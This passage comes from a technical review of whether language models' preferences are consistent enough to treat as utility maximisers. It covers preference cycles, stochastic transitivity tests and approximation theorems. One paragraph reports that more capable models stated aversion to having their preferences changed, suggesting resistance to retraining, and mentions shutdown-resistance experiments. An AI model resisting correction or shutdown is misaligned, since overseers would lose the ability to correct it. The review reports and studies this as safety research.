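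These rates are not directly comparable with the figure of under 1% for random triples of events, because Jahan and colleagues exclude as untestable any triple in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons. Such triples cannot contain a cycle, so leaving them out raises the rate. If the comparisons come in an arbitrary order, a judge with cycles in 2% of all triples would have a measured rate of about 3%.

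*TrustJudge* (2025) uses a broader definition that also counts certain ties as violations, such as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. This can easily happen if each answer is slightly better than the next and the judge notices only larger differences. Including such cases makes the violation rate higher than the rate of cycles alone for the same judge.

Cycles can also cluster in particular documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes a test of four judges, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Violations were sparse overall, but between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. On its worst document, Mistral Small 3.1 formed cycles in 17 of the 56 possible triples of summaries, or 30.4%. Flipping a coin for each comparison would produce 14 cycles on average. A judge can therefore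 have a low overall cycle rate even if its verdicts on one document are no more consistent than chance.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that cycles are common, and more frequent when the items are close in quality or the judge is weaker. The same model will therefore show a lower rate of cycles on a test with very different options than on one with similar options.

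### What a cycle rate says about the axioms

A single genuine cycle violates transitivity. Five hundred events contain about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles. Even after finding no cycles in 1,000 random triples, a tester could be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

The rate also depends on how many answers the tester combines. Suppose a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, and gives each of these answers 80% of the time. The chance of a cycle is then:

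- 16% if the tester asks about each pair once;
- 9% if the tester takes the majority of three answers;
- well under 1% if the tester takes the majority of 21 answers.

Combining a model's answers is a sensible way to estimate its underlying ranking. But if an AI agent acts on its first answer, its choices among these options will form cycles 16% of the time, no matter how consistent its averaged preferences are.

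The cycle rate doesn't measure independence. A low rate also doesn't show that preferences are complete, because a model with many preferential gaps might have no cycles.

### Does consistency rise with capability?

Among the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the more capable ones clearly had more consistent preferences. They had fewer preference cycles, a utility function fit their choices better, and their errors on lotteries were smaller. But most of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the weakest could hardly follow the questions, so part of the trend may reflect the ability to understand the test.

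Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The choices covered four topics: policies, and saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and topic. Model size made little difference. The small Qwen3.5 9B scored 93.6%, and the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 scored 93.4%. The topic mattered more, with averages from 92.1% for policies to 98.6% for religions.

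The evidence from judges doesn't show a simple upward trend either, since Gemini-2.5-flash is newer than GPT-4o but formed cycles far more often. Consistency probably rises steeply as models become able to understand the questions, then levels off below 100%. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the levelling off could be temporary.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

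A utility function fitted to a model's questionnaire answers helps predict danger only if it also predicts what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in part with questions that were open-ended but still hypothetical, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model does better work when an outcome it prefers depends on the result. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman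 collected 8,400 such comparisons and also used the tasks to test other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Promise a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Add a plea for good work | 76.8% |
| Call the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promise a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% figure is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any of the four tasks. The plea for good work improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement.

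The models may have treated the sponsor as fiction, or a well-trained assistant may do equally good work for any acceptable cause. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, which is evidence against the first explanation. The second remains plausible, and it would mean that these preferences are real but have little influence on effort. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The link between stated preferences and behaviour thus seems to depend on the kind of behaviour.

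Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models stated a stronger aversion to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This might suggest that such models would resist retraining, though the researchers caution that the result does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. A safety case could not rely on reassuring answers to a questionnaire either. The shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues are more informative about whether models resist control, because they recorded what models did.

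## Are those inconsistencies random noise around one utility function?

Researchers who find cycles or unstable answers in a language model usually assume that the model has one utility function and chooses with random error, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they fitted their Thurstone model. If this is correct, the errors cancel out over many answers, the averages recover the utility function, and theorems about utility maximisers still describe the agent approximately. But some inconsistencies might persist however many answers a tester collects. In that case, no single utility function describes the agent, and averaging hides the inconsistencies.

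Suppose an agent picks a safe option over a dangerous one in 70% of runs. Under the logit model, quadrupling the utility difference would raise that share to 97%, so a designer could make the agent safer by widening the gap. Now suppose the agent has two rankings, and in 30% of runs it follows the one that puts the dangerous option first. A tester would see the same 70%, but widening the gap within each ranking would not raise it.

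### What one utility function implies

If choices come from a single utility function plus random error, the choice rates for different pairs constrain one another. The best-known constraint is *strong stochastic transitivity*: if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates.

The logit model implies this, and so does the Thurstone model when every pair has the same amount of noise. Both have the form

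P(X over Y) = F(u(X) − u(Y))

where F increases with the utility difference and equals one half when the difference is zero. If A beats B at least half the time, u(A) is at least u(B). Likewise, u(B) is at least u(C). The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either of them. Since F is increasing, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

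For example, suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Under both the logit and Thurstone models, it should pick A over C about 78% of the time. Another increasing F would give a different figure, but never one below 70%. If the model picks A over C only 55% of the time, no utilities can fit, because A and C would have to be closer in value than A and B even though C is no better than B.

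The majority choices in this example still rank A first, B second and C third, so there is no cycle and a search for cycles would miss the violation. Researchers also use two weaker conditions. *Moderate* stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two rates, and *weak* stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

| How often A beats C | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
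|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 65% | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 55% | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A failure of the strong condition does not rule out a single utility function, because some pairs may be harder to compare than others. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) discusses a model by the economists Kevin He and Paulo Natenzon that accounts for this by dividing each utility difference by a distance between the two options. Its choice rates always satisfy the moderate condition but can violate the strong one. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and −0.2, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviations are 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 53% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues gave each event its own noise level, so their model can produce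 this pattern too.

Even the weak condition can fail when errors are less regular. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) illustrates this with three dice. Each die has a fixed average, yet the first can usually beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

### Testing for a single ordering

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for violations of the strong condition in seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city had more inhabitants and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with four wordings and both orders of presentation.

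They ranked the items by how often each one won. For every triple, they then measured how far the choice rate between the top and bottom items fell short of what the strong condition requires. Some shortfall would arise by chance, since each rate comes from a limited number of answers. To estimate how much, they fitted an increasing curve that predicted each pair's choice rate from the difference between the items' overall win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. (This approximation works best when the items' utilities are close together.)

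The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order of presentation separately, so neither mixing prompts nor a preference for the first option can fully explain it. Its size varied widely. OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on moral dilemmas was 9.2 percentage points above chance. Qwen 3.6 35B's on city populations was 0.02 points above chance, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

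Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the data. But their test only rejects a single ordering with the same kind of noise for every item, so noise that varies between pairs might explain some of the violations. Such noise would not explain one of their examples, which violates even the weak condition. In that example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

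In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling error by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model's output distribution. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse and told them to answer "1" or "2". Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total, each covering all 21 pairs of principles.

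In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer on every pair, as the weak condition requires. This is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of the possible answer patterns for 21 pairs are transitive. But a set could fail because one pair was at 51% instead of 49%, so we can't tell from a failure alone how serious the inconsistency is.

A stricter test required every answer to agree with the ranking at least 90% of the time, and only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 had a consistent ranking in nine of its 12 sets but never met the 90% standard. A sensible judge who considers two acts almost equally wrong would also fail the stricter test, so failing it isn't necessarily a fault.

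The effect of presentation order is harder to explain as random noise. Swapping the two acts in every question changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked a driver who deliberately runs over a squirrel as the worst of seven offenders. After the swap, the driver came second from the bottom. The probabilities contained no sampling error, so asking the same question more times would not have changed either result.

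### Would several orderings fit better?

A group of people who each have consistent preferences can have inconsistent ones collectively, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Something similar could happen in a language model, which learns from text by millions of people who disagree. Suppose a model picks one of four rankings at random each time it answers:

- A, B, C: 40% of the time
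- B, C, A: 20% of the time
- C, A, B: 20% of the time
- C, B, A: 20% of the time

It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. The majority choices form a cycle, although every ranking is transitive.

Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures with up to five orderings. Each ordering had its own logit noise and its own probability of a random answer, as when a model refuses to judge and says it is flipping a coin. They then measured the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering accounts for every choice and 2 if two have equal weight. They also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and tested how well the fits predicted those choices. The mixtures usually predicted them as well as a single ordering or better, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

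A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. About 14% of the triples that included Denver violated the strong condition, compared with an average of 6% in that task. The model seems to have a specific confusion about Denver, which would distort its choices in the same way no matter how often a tester repeated the questions.

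Mixtures do not explain all the violations, though. These are some of the results, with the shortfall measured separately for each wording and order of presentation:

| Model and task | Median shortfall above chance | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, city populations | 0.02 points | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 3.3 points | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 points | 1.0 |
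| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 7.8 points | 4.9 |

In the second and third rows, the fitting procedure selected a single ordering even though the choices violated the condition that a single ordering with equal noise implies. Something else must cause these violations. It may be noise that differs between pairs, or correlated noise, which Chawla and colleagues say their method can't distinguish from multiple orderings.

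Wasson and colleagues found even less support for mixtures. Only 13 of their 60 sets were consistent with any mixture of transitive rankings, while 36 were consistent with one majority ranking. Mixtures can fit worse despite being more flexible because neither condition implies the other. The four rankings above form a mixture without a majority ranking. Conversely, suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. It has a majority ranking, but no mixture could produce these choices, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

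Chawla and colleagues checked whether mixtures improved predictions, while Wasson and colleagues required an essentially exact fit. A model that always picked A over B and B over C would fail Wasson and colleagues' test if it picked A over C 99% of the time. The low pass rate on that test shows that mixtures are not exactly right, but they could still be useful approximations.

Wasson and colleagues also showed that averaging can create consistency. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a majority ranking and also fitted a mixture. All four rankings put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted a mixture after averaging, although none of its 12 sets did. Averaging can produce a good fit but never remove one, because the average of several mixtures is always another mixture. A tester who pools answers from different prompts before looking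 for inconsistency may therefore find a ranking that the model doesn't follow under any of those prompts.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a question reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. Ford and colleagues used this fact in their study of willingness to pay. They divided each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility function + persistent discrepancy + random error

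The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. For some questions, the model had to state the most the person would pay for one item. For others, it had to compare two items with listed prices and state how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Each model answered 300 questions, 15 times each. Averaging 15 independent answers reduces the standard deviation of the random error to about a quarter of that for a single answer, but doesn't reduce the persistent discrepancy.

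For five models, the average answers were incompatible with a single utility function in all nine combinations of item type and customer description. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they were incompatible in four, but this doesn't make it the most consistent model, because its answers were probably so noisy that persistent discrepancies were harder to detect. Its error for hotels was the largest, at 45% of the typical price.

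The best-fitting utility function missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels. The sets of questions also differed, so the larger error may not be due to hotels themselves.

Most of the disagreement was between the two types of question, separate valuations and direct comparisons. Depending on the model, the difference between two separate valuations conflicted with the direct comparison in 42% to 88% of cases. In 2% to 13% of cases, the two methods favoured opposite offers by more than sampling error could explain. When Ford and colleagues used only direct comparisons and checked whether two small steps added up to one large one, the conflicts were generally smaller and occurred in 6% to 69% of cases. About 5% would conflict by chance. So for some models, one utility function might approximately describe the answers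 to one type of question but not to both types together.

These tests assume that a dollar is always worth the same utility, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. Even so, an agent that buys on someone's behalf would act on the model's estimates, and more repetitions would not make those estimates consistent.

### Where a single order fits

The clearest evidence for a stable ranking comes from investment choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They averaged the log-odds from both orders of presentation to remove position bias.

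Eleven of the 12 models satisfied transitivity in at least 95% of the triples that could reveal a violation, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%. Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk. All 12 also passed a continuity test, in which the researchers gradually improved a portfolio from worse than a fixed alternative to better and checked that the model's preference switched along the way.

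A simple utility function summarised the choices well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. For the seven open-weight models, it explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the scores behind their answers. All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. For example, one portfolio might return 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Gemma 4 31B's estimated β of 0.004 favours the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.011 favours the safer one.

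The models did much worse on *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. Under the logit model, adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk, and scored the result from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no change. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds.

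This result is less serious than it sounds because the score partly measures how decisive a model is. The same change in utility produces a larger change in the odds for a more decisive model, and the paper estimates that Gemma 4 31B was the most decisive of the 12 models and Llama 3.1 8B the least. If the odds in favor of an option fall from 1,000,000 to 1 down to 70,000 to 1, the model will still almost always choose it. The extra option matters mainly when the original two are nearly equal in value.

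Models probably choose consistently between portfolios because two numbers in the prompt contain everything relevant to the choice. Moral dilemmas and jokes have many features, and a model may weigh different ones in different pairs. Chawla and colleagues also found that a single ordering was adequate for both Gemma models on city populations and half-lives. Gemma 4 31B also needed only one for moral dilemmas, but about three for jokes. Consistent choices between portfolios would therefore not justify assuming a stable utility function for decisions about shutdown.

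Buchanan and Foster removed position bias before testing transitivity, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. An agent that sees its options only once, in one order, will behave more like the models in the Wasson study.

### Has the prompt changed the option?

A model could also have stable preferences but judge different things when prompted differently. For example, telling a joke at a comedy club and printing the same joke in a school newsletter are different options.

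In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in different contexts: with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. In a separate test of how Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries, changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the sampling temperature.

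These shifts are too systematic to be sampling noise, but Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the context changed the models' preferences or their beliefs about what the user wanted. If it changed their beliefs, one utility function could still describe all their choices, provided it treated each outcome in each context as a separate option. However, any behaviour looks consistent if every prompt creates new options, as with the fruit trader's apples at different hours.

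A tester could start to separate these explanations by measuring ordinary noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the spread of answers across 10 repetitions of one prompt with the spread across 30 variants of it at temperature zero. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tests whether choice rates vary more between prompts than natural noise would explain. Such comparisons can show that wording affects the answers, but they can't show why it does.

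The tester could then add the same detailed description of the options to every context, stating who will see the result and what will happen after each choice. If the rankings now agree, the original contexts had probably changed what the model thought it was choosing. If they still differ, the model's preferences probably depend on the context. The description should leave out what the user hopes the model will choose, since that would give the model an instruction to follow.

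A tester could also distinguish independent noise from a mixture of rankings by asking about all three pairs of A, B and C in the same conversation. If the model with four rankings described above draws a new ranking for every answer, its choices will form a cycle 28% of the time. If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, they will never form a cycle. The tester would have to check that the model wasn't just making its later answers match its earlier ones.

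Redescribing the options cannot make all of the existing data fit a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues found violations even with the wording and order of presentation held fixed, and Wasson and colleagues found large changes when they altered only the order. It would be unreasonable to count a cruel act as a different act because it appeared second.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have had much the same argument about human choices for more than fifty years. In 1969 Amos Tversky reported that some people systematically violated transitivity when choosing between specially designed gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking.

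In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive, since a person whose ranking varies from moment to moment can produce the same choice rates. They found that mixtures of transitive rankings were consistent with the data from many of the studies. Wasson and colleagues, however, found that such mixtures usually failed to fit language models' moral choices.

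Whether people's inconsistencies are random noise around one utility function remains open. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputed how Regenwetter and colleagues tested their mixture models, and *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Their model assumes that people compare gambles one feature at a time, which can produce preference cycles without randomness.

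Regenwetter and colleagues wanted evidence beyond reasonable doubt before calling a person intransitive. A safety argument that relies on transitivity should instead require strong evidence that the model is transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides a suitable method. It assumes that the weak condition fails, and accepts transitivity only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A tester who collected too few answers would therefore be unable to certify a model, whereas under the usual approach a small sample makes a model more likely to pass.

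## Does almost satisfying the axioms make an agent almost an expected utility maximiser?

An agent that almost satisfies the axioms is almost an expected utility maximiser if its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and its violations of independence are all below some small ε. Its utility function is then close to some expected utility function, and we can calculate how close. Chambers and Echenique prove results of this kind for lotteries, bets on unknown events and delayed rewards.

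### Repairing four choices

Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents violated independence by preferring lottery B to A, but C (a 20% chance of $4,000) to D (a 25% chance of $3,000). Cumulative prospect theory reproduces this pattern. In this model, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Chambers and Echenique use parameters that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated in 1996, with which the model ranks C only just above D. If D's chance of winning rises from 25% to 27%, the model ranks it above C, and the choices no longer conflict. A shift of 0.02 in the mixing odds therefore repairs the violation. (About 0.003 would be enough.)

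This repairs only these four choices. To find out how badly the model violates the axiom elsewhere, we need a scale that applies to every lottery.

### A bound for every lottery

As in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, let a lottery's utility u be the chance of the best prize that the agent finds equally good. Suppose lottery P is worth α₀ on this scale and lottery Q is worth α₁. A mixture that yields P with probability λ and Q otherwise should then be worth λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁. Chambers and Echenique's condition, *ε-reduction of compound lotteries*, requires the mixture's actual value α to be within ε of that figure:

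|α − (λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁)| < ε

The prospect theory model fails this condition at ε = 0.02. It treats a sure $3,000 as equal to a 93.7% chance of $4,000, so a 25% chance of $3,000 should be worth 0.234, but its value in the model is 0.198. The gap is wider at a 70% chance, which should be worth 0.656 but has a value of 0.582. The smallest ε that covers the whole model is therefore at least 0.07, more than three times the shift that repaired the four choices.

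Chambers and Echenique's theorem also assumes that the best and worst lotteries are certain prizes, and that the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best prize to a lower one. If ε-reduction holds as well, there is exactly one expected utility function ℓ that agrees with u on every certain prize, and for any lottery with k possible outcomes, where k is at least 2,

|u − ℓ| < (k − 1)ε

The proof adds outcomes one at a time. For two outcomes, the bound is the axiom itself. A lottery with three outcomes is a mixture of one outcome and a two-outcome lottery. The value of the two-outcome lottery is already off by up to ε, and mixing in the third outcome adds at most another ε of error, as does each further outcome.

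Conversely, if u is within ε of an expected utility function that agrees with it on the certain prizes, the agent satisfies the condition with 4ε. So if a tester finds a single mixture whose value is off by 0.2, no such function is within 0.05 of u everywhere.

With d + 1 prizes, the formula gives a bound of dε for a lottery that could yield any of them, which is the paper's overall bound. When there are at least three prizes, we can lower this bound to (d − 1)ε. Gambles between the best and worst prizes have no error because they define the scale, so the induction can start from such a gamble and add the other d − 1 prizes.

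### Many outcomes

When ε = 0.02, the error for a two-outcome lottery is less than 0.02. With 51 outcomes, the bound on the error reaches 1, the full length of the scale, so it rules nothing out. This would be a serious limitation for an agent whose actions could have hundreds of outcomes.

The bound grows this quickly only because the proof adds one outcome at a time. We can instead split the 51 outcomes roughly in half, split each half again, and continue until every group contains a single outcome, which takes six rounds. When we recombine two groups, their errors average instead of adding up, so each round adds at most ε and the total is at most 6ε.

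Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants in a Theorem*, worked out the best possible version of this argument for functions that are nearly convex, meaning that their value at a mixture exceeds the average of their values at its parts by at most ε. Both u − ℓ and ℓ − u have this property, so the result applies here. With ε = 0.02, the bounds are:

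| Possible outcomes | Adding one at a time | Splitting into groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 51 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1,001 | 20.00 | 0.20 |

The last column gives the worst case, in which all the outcomes are equally likely. For a particular lottery, Dilworth and colleagues' formula equals ε times the average number of yes-or-no questions, asked in the best order, needed to find out which outcome occurred. With 51 equally likely outcomes, this takes an average of 5.75 questions. If one outcome has a 99% chance and 50 others share the remaining 1%, it takes only 1.06, and the bound falls to 0.021. A large number of possible outcomes is therefore not a serious problem, especially when most of them are unlikely.

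### Relaxing independence itself

Chambers and Echenique also relax the independence axiom directly. Suppose the agent is indifferent between lotteries P and Q, and we mix each with a third lottery R in the same proportions. Under *ε-independence*, the agent may prefer one mixture to the other, but changing the proportions of Q and R in the second mixture by less than ε restores indifference.

They use this to derive a weaker bound of (d + 1)²ε for d + 1 prizes. The proof replaces each prize in a lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst prizes. Each replacement can shift each of the lottery's probabilities by up to ε, so after d + 1 replacements, each of the d + 1 probabilities may be off by up to (d + 1)ε. These errors add up to at most (d + 1)²ε. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.18 for three prizes and exceeds 1 for eight or more.

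A shorter argument gives a much tighter bound. Replacing each lottery in a mixture of two with its equivalent gamble applies ε-independence twice, so the mixing odds shift by less than 2ε in total. Since both lotteries have values between 0 and 1, the mixture's value changes by less than 2ε. An agent that satisfies ε-independence therefore satisfies the earlier condition with 2ε, and every bound in the table holds when doubled. For three prizes the overall bound falls from 0.18 to 0.04, and for 51 equally likely outcomes it is 0.23.

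Chambers and Echenique leave open whether the converse holds, that is, whether being close to expected utility guarantees a small violation of ε-independence. It doesn't. Suppose an agent finds P, Q and R equally good, and every mixture of Q and R as good as R, but values an even mixture of P and R 0.001 more. No shift in the odds between Q and R can make up this difference, so the agent violates ε-independence for every ε, even if its utilities are always within 0.001 of expected utility. To find out how far an agent is from expected utility, a tester should therefore measure violations by the change in a mixture's value, as ε-reduction does, rather than by the change in odds needed to restore indifference.

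### Ulam's question

The results on bets and delayed rewards use a method that grew out of a question Stanisław Ulam asked in 1940: when must a function that approximately satisfies an equation lie close to one that satisfies it exactly? Donald Hyers gave the first substantial answer in 1941, for the equation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Suppose the two sides of f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) never differ by more than ε. Setting y equal to x shows that f(2x) is within ε of 2f(x), so f(2x)/2 estimates f(x) to within ε/2. Doubling again changes the estimate by at most ε/4, then by at most ε/8, and so on. The sequence f(2x)/2, f(4x)/4, f(8x)/8, … therefore converges to a value g(x) that is at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε away from f(x). The function g satisfies the equation exactly, because after n doublings the two sides differ by at most ε/2ⁿ, which tends to zero. Mathematicians call this property Hyers–Ulam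 stability.

### Bets on unknown events

Chambers and Echenique apply the doubling argument to bets whose payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. They assume the agent would be risk-neutral if it knew the odds. Let u(x) be the certain payment that the agent finds as good as bet x. Independence implies that a bet paying the average of x's and y's payoffs in every state is worth the average of u(x) and u(y).

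If the violation never exceeds $1, the states can be assigned fixed probabilities under which the agent values every bet to within $2 of its expected payoff. The bound is the same for any number of states. An error of up to $2 is negligible for a bet worth $1 million, but it makes the guarantee nearly useless for a bet worth about $3.

But violations may grow with the stakes. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff in that range. It values a bet that pays $100 on heads at $40, and does the same for a bet that pays $100 on tails. But a combination of half of each bet pays $50 however the coin lands, so the agent values it at $50, a violation of $10. At stakes 1,000 times higher, the violation is $10,000. No fixed limit on the size of violations holds for this agent at all stakes, so the theorem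 doesn't apply to it.

This agent's preferences are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number never changes which of two bets it prefers. Chambers and Echenique prove that if a scale-invariant agent's violations of independence stay below a fixed limit, however large, the agent satisfies independence exactly. Any violation would double when the stakes doubled, and would eventually exceed the limit. If a tester finds a $1 violation at stakes of $100, the same agent will have a $10,000 violation at stakes of $1 million.

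Other agents become less sensitive to ambiguity as the stakes rise. Chambers and Echenique give two examples, one that dislikes ambiguity and one that seeks it, whose valuations stay within one unit of the expected payoff at any stakes. Low-stakes tests of such agents would exaggerate the problem.

### Rewards over time

For delayed rewards, the axiom corresponding to independence is *stationarity*, which requires a given delay to have the same effect whenever it begins. Let d(t) be the value today of $1 received at time t. Stationarity means that d(s + t) = d(s) × d(t), so the agent must discount exponentially, by the same percentage each year.

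Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so Hyers's argument applies. If the two sides never differ by more than a factor of 1.05, the agent's discounting stays within a factor of 1.05 of an exponential curve at every date.

Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, fails this condition. Suppose $1 in t years is worth 1/(1 + 0.1t) today. The two sides of the equation differ by a factor of 1.33 for two successive delays of 10 years, and by a factor of 5.8 for two delays of 100 years. The factor grows without limit as the delays lengthen. Such an agent could seem nearly consistent in an experiment lasting a few months and still be far from any exponential discounter over a century.

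An exact result also holds for an agent whose discount factor d(t) falls steadily towards zero. Let f(t) = 1/d(t), the number of dollars at time t that are worth as much as $1 now. If f(s + t) is always within 5 of f(s) × f(t), the agent must be a perfect exponential discounter. For the proof, multiply the discrepancy f(s + t) − f(s)f(t) by f(r), for any third delay r. Both resulting terms are close to f(r + s + t), and comparing them with it shows that the product is at most 10 + 5f(t) in absolute value. This bound does not depend on r, but f(r) grows without limit as r increases, so the discrepancy must be zero.

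In both exact results, the relaxed axiom allows a fixed deviation from the exact axiom. As the amounts involved grow, this deviation shrinks toward zero relative to them, so for these agents the relaxed axiom is equivalent to the exact one.

### Nearly additive probabilities

Hyers's method works only for quantities that can be doubled indefinitely. It doesn't apply to an agent's beliefs about events, because no event is twice "it rains tomorrow". Nigel Kalton and James Roberts found another method for functions that assign numbers to sets, such as an agent's probabilities for events.

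Suppose that whenever two events A and B can't both happen, the agent's probability for "A or B" is within 0.01 of the sum of its probabilities for A and for B. We could try to construct consistent probabilities by adding up the agent's probabilities for the individual states in each event. But with 1,000 states, the errors could add up to almost 10, while probabilities only range from 0 to 1.

Kalton and Roberts proved in 1983 that every approximately additive function is close to an exactly additive one. The distance between them is at most a constant multiple of the original error, and the constant does not depend on the number of states. Their proof cuts overlapping events into pieces and reassembles the pieces without overlaps. It does this using expander graphs, which are sparse networks where every small enough group of nodes has at least as many neighbours as members.

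Kalton and Roberts showed that the constant is at most 44.5. Later work reduced this bound to 38.8, and *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) reduced it to about 18.71. In the example, some additive function therefore lies within 0.19 of the agent's probabilities on every event. *Approximate modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) proved that the constant is at least 3, so no general guarantee could give a bound tighter than 0.03 in the example.

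That leaves a wide range, and 0.19 is a large error for a probability. The nearby function may also take negative values or not sum to exactly 1, so turning it into a probability distribution could add a little more error. Still, a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states is much better than one that becomes meaningless after about a hundred states.

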